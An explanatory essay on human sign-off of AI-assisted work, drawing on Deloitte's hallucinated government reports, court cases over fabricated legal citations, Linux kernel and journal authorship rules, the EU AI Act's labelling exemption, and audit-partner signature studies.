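# Human sign-off on AI-generated work, and whether a named signer improves its quality

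## What a sign-off is and how it could change quality

A sign-off is a recorded act by which a person, the signer, approves a piece of work for release and accepts responsibility for it. Auditors sign accounts and doctors sign prescriptions, and organisations increasingly ask for a sign-off on work partly drafted by generative AI, software that produces text or code on request. Such drafting is now common. According to Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services*, 76% of firms in a 2026 survey by the Management Consultancies Association, a trade body, used AI for research, and about two thirds used it to produce written content. Whether the signer's name improves the released work depends largely on what happens between receiving the draft and signing it.

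### The Deloitte welfare report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review an automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that do not exist and attributed a made-up quotation to a federal judge. Jacobs reports in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund* that the original reference list had 141 works and the corrected one had 127.

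Deloitte (2025) explained in a September letter to the Department of Finance that, just before issuing the report, its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool only to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete the citations from a list of sources. Staff then reviewed the output, correcting some errors but missing others.

Writing, reviewing, approving, being named and being liable were separate in this case, though people often treat them as one thing. Deloitte's staff wrote the report with help from software. A reviewer, the person who checks work for errors before release, went over the software's output. Somebody approved the report, which only means deciding that it could be released; a partner can do that on a colleague's word without reading a page. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), the shorter companion document, went out under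 the firm's name, with a notice that the firm accepts no duty of care to anyone except the Australian Government. But an assurance report that Deloitte wrote for ClearView, a financial company, has a partner's own name beneath the firm's. The firm itself refunded the department a little over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive.

(Publishing often adds a curator, who selects, edits and arranges AI-generated outputs. A curator may do some reviewing along the way, or none.)

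These acts used to happen together more often than they do now. Someone who had written forty pages on welfare law had normally read about the subject. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes how this assumption fails for AI-written changes that people submit to software projects. A change may be polished and pass its automatic tests, yet leave it unclear who checked its assumptions or who will maintain it. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe a similar problem in offices, where "creators" prompt an AI system for reports in fields they do not know and "reviewers" have to repair and endorse the result. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) proposes that academic peer reviewers own a review if they understand its judgments and can defend them, regardless of what drafted the words. A signature alone is weak evidence of that, since people can sign things they could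 not defend.

### Identifiability, accountability, responsibility and liability

Identifiability is whether a given audience can trace a piece of work to a particular person. In December 2025, Accounting Times' *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm* (2025) relayed a newspaper report that the partner in charge was "retiring" from the partnership, but gave no name. The September letter shows more clearly why the audience matters. A Deloitte partner signed it, but the Department of Finance blacked out the signature block before releasing the letter under freedom of information law, so the department could identify the signer and the public could not.

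Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to someone who can reward or punish it. A person can be identifiable without being accountable. If a firm logs who reviewed each document but never opens the log, its reviewers answer to nobody. An organisation can also be accountable when no individual is identifiable. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's listing as an approved supplier. Deloitte would have had to answer to the department even if nobody could work out which employee let the invented books through. Named accountability is a narrower kind, attached to an individual whose name the organisation records or publishes with the work.

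Responsibility is a looser term, used here to mean the duty to make sure work is sound, and the blame or credit a person deserves for how they carry out that duty. An analyst who pastes in a reference without opening it is responsible for that reference, even if no log exists and nobody ever asks about it. Dividing responsibility among several people and a machine is harder, and theories differ on how to do it.

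Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or put it right. A firm can be liable for work that no individual signed, and a report can end a partner's career even if the partner owes the client nothing. The law may also cap liability, whoever is at fault. Deloitte's letters, for example, include a standard statement that a scheme under professional standards legislation limits the firm's liability. The software cannot be liable because, as Tate and Yang note, the law treats it as property.

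### How a name could change quality

Reviewers of AI output are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams that mix people and AI, argues that polish makes this worse because fluent text gets less scrutiny when it needs more, but it offers no measurements to support this. The Deloitte case loosely fits the argument, since false citations got through even though the firm had trained its staff to compare AI output with the source materials. However, haste or ignorance of the field could also explain why the staff missed them.

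A name might counter this bias by making the signer check more, because the signer could be penalized for errors still present when the work is released. The strength of this incentive depends on the chance that somebody discovers an error, the chance that they trace it to the signer, and the size of the penalty. A published name raises the chance of tracing but does much less to raise the chance of discovery, so a signer who expects nobody to look up the footnotes has little reason to fear errors in them. In Deloitte's case, discovery depended on Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who knew the work of the people cited. Some people also read more carefully simply because their name is on the page, even if they don't fear a penalty.

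Requiring a named signer could also improve quality by changing who agrees to sign, even if nobody tries harder. People who cannot judge the work may decline, leaving signers who are better at spotting errors. But this selection could just as easily lower quality, because the best experts have the most reputation to lose and plenty of other work, so they may decline too. Tate and Yang warn that when overloaded experts resign, their replacements may be junior colleagues who trust AI text more and sign it off rapidly. They draw on a panel discussion and conversations with organisations, which makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how often it occurs.

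A signer can also raise the average quality of released work by withholding documents they have doubts about, without correcting any of them.

The last way a sign-off could improve quality is through readers, who learn over time whose work to trust. Clients can rarely assess a consultant's report themselves, and Eddie Senatore, a former Deloitte partner, told Accounting Times that this makes reputation paramount for accounting firms. Colleagues seem to learn whom to trust in a similar way. In the survey behind *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 149 respondents (15.0%) complained of AI output that looked unreviewed, and one worker promised to be "on guard for any future work" from such a sender. These are reports of lost trust, and they do not show that the senders improved.

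A firm's name is a crude guide to whether a report was carefully checked. The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) described fake footnotes in PwC Middle East's publications and noted that EY and KPMG had already retracted reports after similar findings. A reader who learns to distrust all three firms still doesn't know which of their many thousands of employees check references. The reader could learn more from an individual's name, provided the same people sign often enough to build up a record and somebody keeps finding the errors.

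Requiring a named signer can also do harm. The signer may make defensive edits, which protect the signer without helping the reader, such as adding another caveat or cutting a true and useful claim because it is tedious to verify. Some people will refuse to sign, and others will take a long time. Reports waiting for a signature can pile up quickly. Tate and Yang estimate that an AI system can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes that then takes a reviewer hours to correct.

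A sign-off may also make other people less careful. A drafter who expects someone later to catch mistakes has less reason to look for them. In the co-worker survey, 14 respondents objected to colleagues who sent raw AI output with a warning attached, leaving the recipient to do the checking the sender had skipped. Readers can also trust a signed document more than the checking behind it justifies.

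### The detection formula

Comparing these effects requires counting errors. A reviewer catches an error only by looking at the material that contains it and then recognising it as an error, which gives the formula:

**share of errors caught = examination rate × recognition rate**

The examination rate is the share of errors that lie in material the reviewer checks. The recognition rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer recognises. The formula is true by arithmetic. If a batch contains E errors, C of them lie in checked material, and R of those are recognised, then R/E = (C/E) × (R/C). The formula assumes that the reviewer fixes every recognised error or stops the document, but a reviewer who is too busy to argue may do neither.

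Another Deloitte report probably shows a failure of examination. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Western Australia wants its money back for a study of university mergers that contained fake references and wrong sums. According to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, the study listed costs of $514 million and $145 million in one scenario but printed their total as $399 million instead of $659 million. Adding the two numbers would have revealed the error, so most likely nobody checked the sum.

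Catching the invented book in the welfare report depended more on recognition. In Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, Rudge said he knew "instantaneously" that something was wrong with it, partly because the title was outside the supposed author's field. A reviewer from another field would have seen a plausible title by a real professor and would have had to look it up.

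Outsiders can't easily tell which of the two rates failed, because Deloitte's own accounts differ. Its September letter described a review that followed the firm's policies but missed some errors. In its chief executive's October apology to the employment department, Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The difference matters for the remedy because a name on the report might get more of the footnotes checked, but reviewers would not know from it which books exist, although it might prompt them to search for a title.

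Suppose an organisation produces 1,000 documents, of which 50 contain one serious error each. The rates below are illustrative; nobody measured them.

| | Examination rate | Recognition rate | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10 | 40 |
| A name raises examination | 0.6 | 0.5 | 15 | 35 |
| Better tools raise recognition | 0.4 | 0.8 | 16 | 34 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.8 | 24 | 26 |

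The reviewer initially examines 40% of the material and recognizes half of the errors in it, catching 10 of 50. If adding a named signer raises the share examined to 60%, 35 errors escape. Tools that raise recognition to 80% do slightly better without a named signer, letting 34 escape. If recognition stays at 50%, even a signer who checks every line of every document misses 25 errors. If the signer reaches 60% by skimming and recognition drops to a third, the signer catches 10 errors, the same number as at the start.

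Selection fits into the same calculation, since a more expert signer has a higher recognition rate. The effect of withholding has to be calculated separately. In the starting example, 40 of the 1,000 released documents contain an error, a rate of 4%. If a nervous signer holds back 100 documents, including 10 of the bad ones, 30 of the 900 released documents contain an error, a rate of about 3.3%. The other 90 documents held back are sound but go unpublished.

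## Choosing who signs and what the signature certifies

Before an organisation picks a signer, it has to decide what the signature certifies. Under existing rules, some signers vouch that they read the sources, others that the facts are correct or that they have the right to submit the work, and some only agree to take the consequences if the work is wrong. Even for a single footnote, such as one citing the invented book in Deloitte's welfare report, the signature would mean something different depending on the rule.

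| What the signer states | What the signer must do about the footnote | What would make the statement false |
|---|---|---|
| "I have read the sources" | Get the book and read the cited passage | The signer never opened the book, even if it exists and supports the claim |
| "I have checked the facts" | Establish that the book exists and supports the claim, perhaps through a colleague | The book does not exist, or nobody looked |
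| "I have the right to submit this" | Make sure that nobody else's rights prevent its use | Someone copied the text without permission (an invented book makes no difference) |
| "I accept responsibility" | Nothing before release | Almost nothing, since it is a promise about what happens later |

Only a signer who vouches for the sources or the facts has a reason to check a library catalogue. Under most real rules, a signature certifies several things at once, and signers don't always notice which ones.

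### Lawyers and the cases they cite

Courts have often faced this question because lawyers keep filing documents that cite cases an AI system made up. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), England's High Court dealt with two sets of false citations together.

In Mr Ayinde's claim about emergency housing, his trainee barrister wrote and signed a court document citing five cases that do not exist. She also wrote that a council must house people while it reviews their applications, when the statute only allows it to. She denied using AI tools for her research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries of search results without realising what they were. Ritchie J, who first heard the matter, could not determine whether she had used AI, but held her responsible for the text "because she puts her name on it".

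The council's solicitor had written to say that he could not find the cases. A paralegal at Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had hired the barrister, repeatedly asked her for copies and eventually received a draft reply, which the barrister asked the centre to review. The centre's supervising solicitor answered, "You can send it, but change 'me' to 'we' and 'I' to 'we'". The paralegal changed the pronouns and sent it. The supervising solicitor had approved the letter, and extended responsibility for it from one person to several, without checking whether the cases existed. The centre did not normally check the citations that barristers gave it.

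That letter went out in the paralegal's name, which misled the judge. Ritchie J could not have known that the barrister had drafted it and the solicitor had approved it. The High Court could clear the paralegal of any fault only because Mr Ayinde had given up the confidentiality of his lawyers' communications, which let the judges read internal emails and notes of calls. The court referred the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators. Ritchie J had already ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

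The other case was a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank. A judicial assistant listed 45 citations in the claimant's papers and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had copied the results into a witness statement without checking them. A barrister had also seen the papers and advised against making the application. The High Court did not refer him to his regulator, partly because he had only given advice and had not put the material before the court.

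The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check it against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before relying on it. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty. The judges compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for the work of a trainee. The comparison leaves some doubt about who must check the sources, since a solicitor who relies on a trainee doesn't normally repeat all of the trainee's work.

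A California appeal court was stricter in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, decided in July 2026. According to *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that reproduces much of the opinion, a lawyer used generative AI to add quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial, then asked his paralegal to verify them. She had verified every source in an earlier draft but, after a brief exchange with him, believed he had checked the additions himself. Nobody had checked them, and some were fictitious.

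The lawyer told the court that his office had a protocol requiring human verification of all AI output. The State Bar's guidance, which he claimed to follow, requires "a lawyer" to review AI output before submission. The judges said the protocol would have been inadequate even if the paralegal had understood him correctly, because the lawyer never planned for himself or any other lawyer to read the cases he had added. They ordered him to pay $1,500.

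The signer may not have to do all of this in person. The court faulted the lawyer for not planning "even to have any other lawyer review" the additions, which suggests that a colleague could check some of them. But it also held that he had to personally review the main authorities his argument relied on. It quoted an earlier California decision requiring attorneys to read the authorities they cite, so a cautious lawyer would read them all.

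A good paralegal with a database can discover that a quotation does not exist, probably as reliably as a lawyer can, but may lack the background to find it suspicious. The lawyer in this case had researched the same issue in the lower court and found no such quotations. The judges thought he should have been alarmed when the AI system supplied quotations making exactly his point, including one supposedly from the state's supreme court 26 years earlier. Only someone who had done the earlier research would notice the discrepancy. In the detection formula, a paralegal could match the lawyer's examination rate and still have a lower recognition rate for such errors.

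Solicitors in England and Wales have more freedom to delegate. Their regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), announced revised guidance on 12 June 2026, after the Court of Appeal clarified that staff who are not authorised lawyers can carry out litigation tasks on behalf of someone who is. Under the SRA's *Effective supervision*, a supervisor remains responsible for all the work but does not have to read all of it. For standardised, low-risk work, a small sample may be enough if it includes work the junior did not choose to show. For high-risk work, the supervisor may need some awareness of every file. A trainee needs more checking than someone with a long record of doing similar work well.

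Sampling would not be enough for citations, though. The SRA's *Misuse of AI*, a warning notice published in August 2026, tells solicitors to "be assured" that every case they name is genuine, relevant, verifiable and helpful to their argument. According to New Law Journal, the SRA received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026. A solicitor who looks up ten of 45 citations has no assurance about the other 35, so somebody has to check them all. The SRA's wording seems to allow a paralegal to do this, as long as the solicitor has good grounds for trusting the check and answers for it.

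The Californian rule takes more of the lawyer's time, which is expensive, but it removes a handover in which each person can assume the other has done the checking. Delegating the check to a paralegal can work just as well for finding cases that do not exist, and perhaps better if the paralegal has a free afternoon and the lawyer has only ten minutes between witnesses. But delegation depends on a record of who checked which draft, and the Californian office seems not to have had one.

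### Picking a signer

The people who signed in these cases were poor choices for different reasons. The High Court described the barrister in *Ayinde* as an "extremely junior lawyer" apparently working beyond her competence. The Californian lawyer was busy with another trial. The solicitor in the Qatar case presumably had the training to look up a judgment but relied on his client instead.

The SRA tells solicitors to consider, before they supervise something, whether they have the expertise to understand it and whether they can oversee it effectively and control it in practice. These questions are sensible for a signer in any field. A signer also needs access to the sources and enough time to use them. Sign-off is a formality unless the signer has the authority to hold the document back over a serious error, even one found the day before a deadline.

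Seniority is a poor substitute for any of this. A head of department is easy to name but may have many other documents to sign that week. The SRA does not require supervisors to be partners, and it warns that a supervisor with their own caseload has less time for other people's work.

Another choice is whether the person who prompted the AI system should sign. That person usually knows which passages came from the software, as the Californian lawyer did and his paralegal apparently did not. But they may be too ready to believe a draft that says what they hoped to find. If someone else signs, they need a copy that marks which parts the software wrote.

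### Programmers and the right to submit code

The developers of Linux, a free operating system, have long required a name on every change to its kernel, the core of the system. A contributor adds a line beginning "Signed-off-by" to certify a short text called the Developer Certificate of Origin, which is mainly about legal rights. As the website Halfbuilt explains, a human has to attest that they have the right to submit the code. The contributor may have written it, adapted it from suitably licensed work, or passed it on unchanged from someone else who gave the same certificate. The certificate does not cover whether the code works, so a contributor could truthfully sign a change with serious bugs.

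Kernel developers added rules about that line when AI coding tools became common. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the policy to a 2025 meeting of maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. They agreed that a human must be accountable for every change. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the sign-off line, because only humans can legally certify the statement it stands for. The human who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, check that it meets the licensing rules, add their own sign-off line and take full responsibility.

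A contributor who signs without reading the code may be telling the truth about their rights to it but breaking the project's rules. An outsider who sees the signature cannot tell whether the contributor reviewed the code.

Maintainers can check whether contributors understand their submissions by asking them questions. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit, or not submit it. A maintainer may ask for a more detailed explanation, or reject the whole submission without a detailed review if the contributor ignores this rule. Questioning tests a signer's understanding better than a signature does, because it is hard to bluff through several rounds of questions about code one has never read, though it takes up the maintainer's time.

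Contributors should also disclose which tools they used, what they asked the tools to do, which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result. For a while the project asked them to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI model. In July 2026 the kernel developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping it. He argued that many people left it out, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Another developer pointed out that the separate disclosure guidelines still applied, and Layton agreed. The instructions no longer mention the line.

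Layton's objection applies to office sign-off forms too. A box for the name of the AI model does little to help the reader judge whether the work is right. A record of which parts of the text the model wrote, and what tests someone ran on them, is more useful because a reviewer can use it to decide where to look.

### Scientific authors

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which set stricter conditions for signing than any of the rules above. Authors must have contributed substantially to the research, helped to write or critically revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of it. A professor who only runs the laboratory and signs its papers does not qualify.

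In 2023 the ICMJE told journals not to list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. *Nature* had announced a similar rule that January, because authorship brings accountability, which software cannot take on. Neither argument depends on how well the software writes or how much of the paper it wrote, so a more capable model would still not qualify as an author. The SRA similarly holds solicitors accountable for AI-assisted work because AI has no separate legal personality.

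Agreeing to be accountable for a whole paper is different from having checked it. The ICMJE expects authors to know which colleague is responsible for which part and to have confidence in one another's contributions. It also tells authors to review AI-generated text carefully, since such text can sound authoritative and still be wrong. But on a paper with twelve authors, each can honestly accept accountability while assuming that another author opened the cited sources. Readers can use the author list to find whom to ask when something looks wrong, but they can't tell from it who checked what unless the journal asks for that separately.

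### The European exemption from labelling

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use AI to generate or manipulate text, and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, to disclose that they did so. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A company can hold that responsibility, so the exemption does not require an individual signer. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the deadline for complying was 2 August 2026. Articles 14 and 26 separately cover human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

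The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out what publishers who sign it must do to use the exemption. Independent experts developed the code (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*), and Reed Smith reports that the Commission has formally assessed it as adequate for showing compliance. Even so, following the code does not conclusively prove that a publisher has obeyed the law.

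Media companies already subject to editorial standards and media regulation can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a written policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describes the staff and procedures used to ensure adequate review before publication. They must also publish contact details for the responsible person, organisation or job function, but they do not have to document the review of any particular text.

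One argument for the exemption is that labels, according to the code, are meant to inform people that content is artificial, not to indicate whether it is trustworthy. A reader who finds a false quotation in an article is helped more by the address of someone responsible for it than by a label. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to pay for review. If every AI-assisted text needed a label, a newspaper that had completely rewritten an AI draft might carry the same icon as a website that published raw output, and readers would learn less from the icon. Keeping a record for each article would also burden a small publisher that puts out dozens of short pieces a day.

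The main objection is that the review is hard to prove. An official who suspects that nobody read a particular article could ask for the publisher's policy and find it in order, but find no record of the article. A publisher who thinks a label will put readers off has a reason to claim the exemption after a quick skim. Article 50(4) sets no minimum for the review, and the code calls only for an "adequate" one. Readers can't tell whether a person wrote an unlabelled text or only glanced at it.

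The EU rule did not apply to Deloitte's welfare report, which was Australian. But if the staff review that Deloitte first described counted as adequate, a European version under the firm's name would have needed no label, even though it cited an invented book.

These objections are weaker for an established newspaper, which has editors, a corrections page and often a press regulator, than for a company that wrote its first editorial policy last summer to avoid a label. One line per article, giving the reviewer's name and what they checked, would answer a good part of these objections and take very little time compared with the review itself. The code permits such a record, but it would have been better to require one from publishers outside the regulated media.

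### A model sign-off statement

The example below is for an invented report on bus services. It combines the legal duty to check against sources with the kernel developers' rules on disclosure.

> **Sign-off for *Regional Bus Services*, version 4**
>
> I approve this version for release and accept responsibility for that decision. Any later change needs a new sign-off.
>
> A language model drafted chapter 3 and completed the list of references. Our staff wrote the rest.
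>
> I opened all 58 works on the list and read the passages we cite. I compared the 11 quotations with the originals. I recalculated the totals in the cost tables from the bus companies' accounts.
>
> Tom Reyes reran the passenger forecasts from the raw data and got the same figures. I read his note but did not repeat his work.
>
> Nobody compared the 2020 passenger counts with ticket records. I am not qualified to judge the engineering estimates in chapter 5, and no engineer has read them.
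>
> Anna Holt, transport analyst, 3 June

The version number is there because of cases like *Del Biaggio*, in which the paralegal had checked an earlier draft and the false quotations were added afterwards. If the paralegal or the lawyer had needed to write "I compared the quotations with the originals" about the final version, they would probably have discovered that neither had done so. Holt also separates her checks from Reyes's, so a reader knows whom to ask about the forecasts. She gives the source she used for each check, because comparing a quotation with the original is very different from asking a chatbot whether it is real.

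The idea for the paragraph on what nobody checked comes from the kernel project. AI assistants that find and fix bugs there must state if they could not build or test a fix, because maintainers were wasting too much time on unverified reports. People should do the same for their own work. The next reader then knows where to start, and whoever is in charge may decide that chapter 5 should wait for an engineer.

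Many organisations would replace all of this with "Reviewed by Anna Holt". That would be true if she had read all 58 works, but she could defend it almost as easily if she had read only the summary. A reader could disprove the longer statement by discovering that one of the 58 works does not exist, since Holt could not have opened it, and she knows this when she signs. Her statement also gives a claimed examination rate of 100% for the references, but not how many errors she would recognise in them.

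The phrase "reviewed by" can work if an organisation defines it. Linux developers use a "Reviewed-by" line, which has a written definition. It means that the reviewer has carried out a technical review, has raised any concerns with the submitter and knows of no problem that should keep the change out. It explicitly does not guarantee that the code will work. This definition is shorter than Holt's statement and suits a project whose members all read it and can question the reviewer in public. A client who receives a consultant's report usually has no shared definition to read and can't question the reviewer in public.

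None of these rules comes with data on error rates, so the argument for the longer statement rests on how particular cases went wrong. A busy signer who has written many of these statements may paste in last month's paragraph and change only the numbers. A nervous one may list nearly everything as unchecked, which is honest but leaves the work undone. An organisation can limit this by setting minimum checks that no signer may skip, such as opening every reference, and by having someone other than the signer decide whether to release work with known gaps. It also has to enforce these rules. After reviewing the legal profession's existing guidance on AI, the High Court concluded that publishing guidance was insufficient on its own, and warned heads of chambers and managing partners that in future cases it would ask what they had done to make lawyers follow it.

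## Deciding whether to publish the signer's name

Anna Holt's sign-off on the bus report could stay in her employer's files, or her name could appear on the report. The best field evidence on how publishing a name affects quality comes from auditing. Several countries have made audit firms name the person in charge of each audit, so researchers can compare audits from before and after the change.

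That individual is the engagement partner, who leads the audit of a company's annual accounts and decides what the audit report will say. British partners have had to sign the report in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. American partners still sign only the firm's name, but since 31 January 2017 the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has required firms to name the partner on a separate form, Form AP, which the PCAOB publishes on its website.

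### How researchers measure the quality of an audit

An audit is bad if the auditor misses a serious error in the accounts or lets it stand, but researchers can't count errors that nobody has found. Some come to light when a company restates its accounts, which happens too late for an early study of a new rule. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li, Stein and colleagues, 2019) examined American data in which companies announced restatements an average of 786 days after the start of the misstated period.

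Researchers therefore look for signs of trouble in the accounts. The most common measure uses accruals, which are amounts a company records before any cash changes hands. A company that expects 3% of its customers never to pay has to record that loss in advance, and a manager who wants higher profits can put it at 1%. Researchers use a statistical model to predict a company's normal accruals from figures such as its sales and equipment, then subtract:

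**discretionary accruals = actual accruals − accruals the model predicts**

A large gap in either direction suggests that managers may have manipulated the profits and that the auditor let them. It can also mean that the company had an unusual year and reported it honestly.

Cunningham and colleagues also scored how likely a company was to have misstated its accounts, based on what misstated accounts usually look like. They also assessed the auditor's opinion on internal controls, the company's own procedures for preventing errors. They used a model to identify the tenth of companies most likely to have a serious weakness in these controls, and counted the auditor's opinion as incorrect if it disagreed with the model. But the model might be wrong, and an auditor who found the controls in order after a month at the company might be right. None of these measures counts escaped errors, the ones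 still present at release.

### The British and Dutch signature rules

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies' accounts for the years before and after the signature rule. Discretionary accruals shrank, fewer companies only just met an earnings target, and audit fees rose. They also compared the British companies with matched American ones and with companies elsewhere in Europe, and still generally found signs of better audits. In one of these comparisons, discretionary accruals in Britain fell by about 4% of a company's assets relative to the foreign companies, a large effect.

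But the rule's effect is hard to isolate because it arrived during the financial crisis, when companies' accounts were changing for many other reasons. Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024), in *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, add that other requirements of the same Companies Act were coming into force too. Comparing British companies with foreign ones removes the effect of the crisis only if the crisis affected both groups' accounts in the same way.

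In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (2014), Blay, Notbohm and colleagues studied a similar rule in the Netherlands. They also used companies from other countries for comparison but detected no substantial change in audit quality, as Cunningham and colleagues report. Both countries required an actual signature, so the form of the rule doesn't explain why the results differ, but differences between the two legal systems might.

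### The American rule and its comparison groups

Studies of the American rule also disagree. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) compared the rule's first year with the year before. Audit quality and fees rose, and auditors finished their reports sooner. The faster reports are slightly odd if partners were checking more, although firms could have put more people on each audit.

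Cunningham and colleagues began with the same kind of comparison, using samples of 2,203 to 3,226 companies. They found lower discretionary accruals, better misstatement scores and higher fees, but also more incorrect opinions on internal controls. In any such comparison, the accounts might have changed that year anyway, because the economy shifted or an existing trend continued.

They therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a group that the rule did not affect:

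**effect of the rule = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group**

The figures in this example are invented. They show average discretionary accruals as a percentage of a company's assets.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies whose partner the public could not identify before | 8.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| Companies that already named their partner | 7.5 | 6.7 | −0.8 |

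Companies in the top row improved by 1.0 points, but companies that already named their partner improved by 0.8 points in the same year, so only the remaining 0.2 points can be attributed to the rule. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, and in the American data the groups mostly did.

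To find a real comparison group, Cunningham and colleagues searched the websites of large American companies for recordings and transcripts of annual shareholder meetings. They found 167 companies that had named their audit partner at these meetings in 2016. If publicity makes partners more careful, the rule should have improved audits less at these companies than at others, because their partners should already have been careful. In a separate comparison, the researchers used companies whose auditors had signed their reports between July 2016 and 30 January 2017, just before the rule took effect.

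Both groups have weaknesses. A partner introduced in a company webcast that hardly anyone watched may not have felt very exposed. A partner signing in November 2016 already knew that the firm would have to name whoever led the next year's audit. The researchers repeated the test with British companies, whose audit partners had been signing since 2009, and again could not detect an effect on quality.

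In the two main comparisons, the rule had no significant effect on eight of the nine quality measures. The exception was that companies recorded bad news in their profits faster, relative to good news, after the rule. Discretionary accruals also fell in some groups of companies, such as those with weak internal controls, but the other measures showed no consistent effect in those groups. With so many combinations tested, a few of these results could be due to chance.

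A result that isn't significant may only mean that the sample was too small to detect a real effect, so the range of plausible effects also matters. The 95% confidence interval for discretionary accruals, in the comparison with companies that already named their partner, ran from a fall of 1.9 percentage points of assets to a rise of 1.4. A modest improvement is still possible, but one as large as in the British study is unlikely. Chan Li worked on both studies, so the difference is hard to attribute to rival researchers with opposite expectations.

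The evidence on cost is also mixed. Audit fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that already named their partner, but not relative to companies whose reports were signed just before the rule. Higher fees could pay for useful work or for the defensive work that audit firms had warned about. Cunningham and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Carcello and Santore (2015) in which named partners gather more evidence and report more cautiously than is optimal.

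### Where the name appears

Cunningham and colleagues suggest two reasons why naming American partners may have done little. The partners already risked lawsuits and penalties from the regulator, so publishing their names added little pressure. They also never had to sign the audit report in their own names. Firms named them on Form AP instead, and had up to 35 days after the report first appeared in a company's official filings to submit it. An investor group had complained about this arrangement before the rule passed, because investors read the audit report itself.

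Bédard and colleagues tested both explanations in Canada, using three rules that took effect over about ten years. From December 2008, auditors in Quebec had to print the partner's permit number on the audit report. Form AP later applied to Canadian companies that were also listed in the United States. A third rule required auditors of the remaining companies to print the partner's name in the report. Each rule covered only some companies, so the researchers could compare Canadian companies with one another, which avoids many of the problems of comparing them with companies in other countries. Canadian auditors also work under less regulatory pressure than American ones, so naming the partner could have a larger effect there.

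The researchers tested eight quality measures for each rule's short-term effects, and the same eight for the long-term effects of the permit number. These measures included later restatements, which the early American study could not use. Only 3 of the 32 results were significant, and all three indicated better audits. If naming had no effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, 32 tests would produce one or two significant results on average. The researchers concluded that the inconsistent findings in earlier studies may not be due to where the name appeared. Their results make it harder to attribute the American result to an obscure form or strict regulators.

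The laboratory evidence is more favourable to signatures. In *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality*, Blay, Gooden and colleagues ran an experimental audit market with and without disclosure rules. Misreporting fell when auditors' identities became known, and fell further when auditors also had to sign. The effects came from participants who were more sensitive to social norms.

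An experimenter can identify a false report directly, without a model of accruals, which is an advantage over the field studies. But misreporting is mainly dishonest, whereas Deloitte's staff do not seem to have known that the book in their footnote was invented. The experiment is therefore better evidence about signers who are tempted to approve work they know is bad than about signers who overlook errors.

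### Signing at the top of the form

When the PCAOB first proposed a signature rule in 2009, it argued that "the act of signing itself" has important psychological effects. A well-known 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues, *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, seemed to support a version of this idea. They reported that people are more honest when they sign a form before filling it in than after. In laboratory experiments, people who signed first exaggerated their results less when claiming payment. In a field experiment with a car insurer, customers who signed first reported driving more miles, which suggested they were more honest, since lower mileage made insurance cheaper.

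The finding did not hold up. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, including all five of the original researchers, ran six further studies with several thousand participants and found no benefit from signing first (*Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*, 2020). In 2021 the blog Data Colada presented evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. About as many customers in the data had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000, which doesn't match how people drive. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September. Data Colada later reported signs of tampering in one of the laboratory experiments too.

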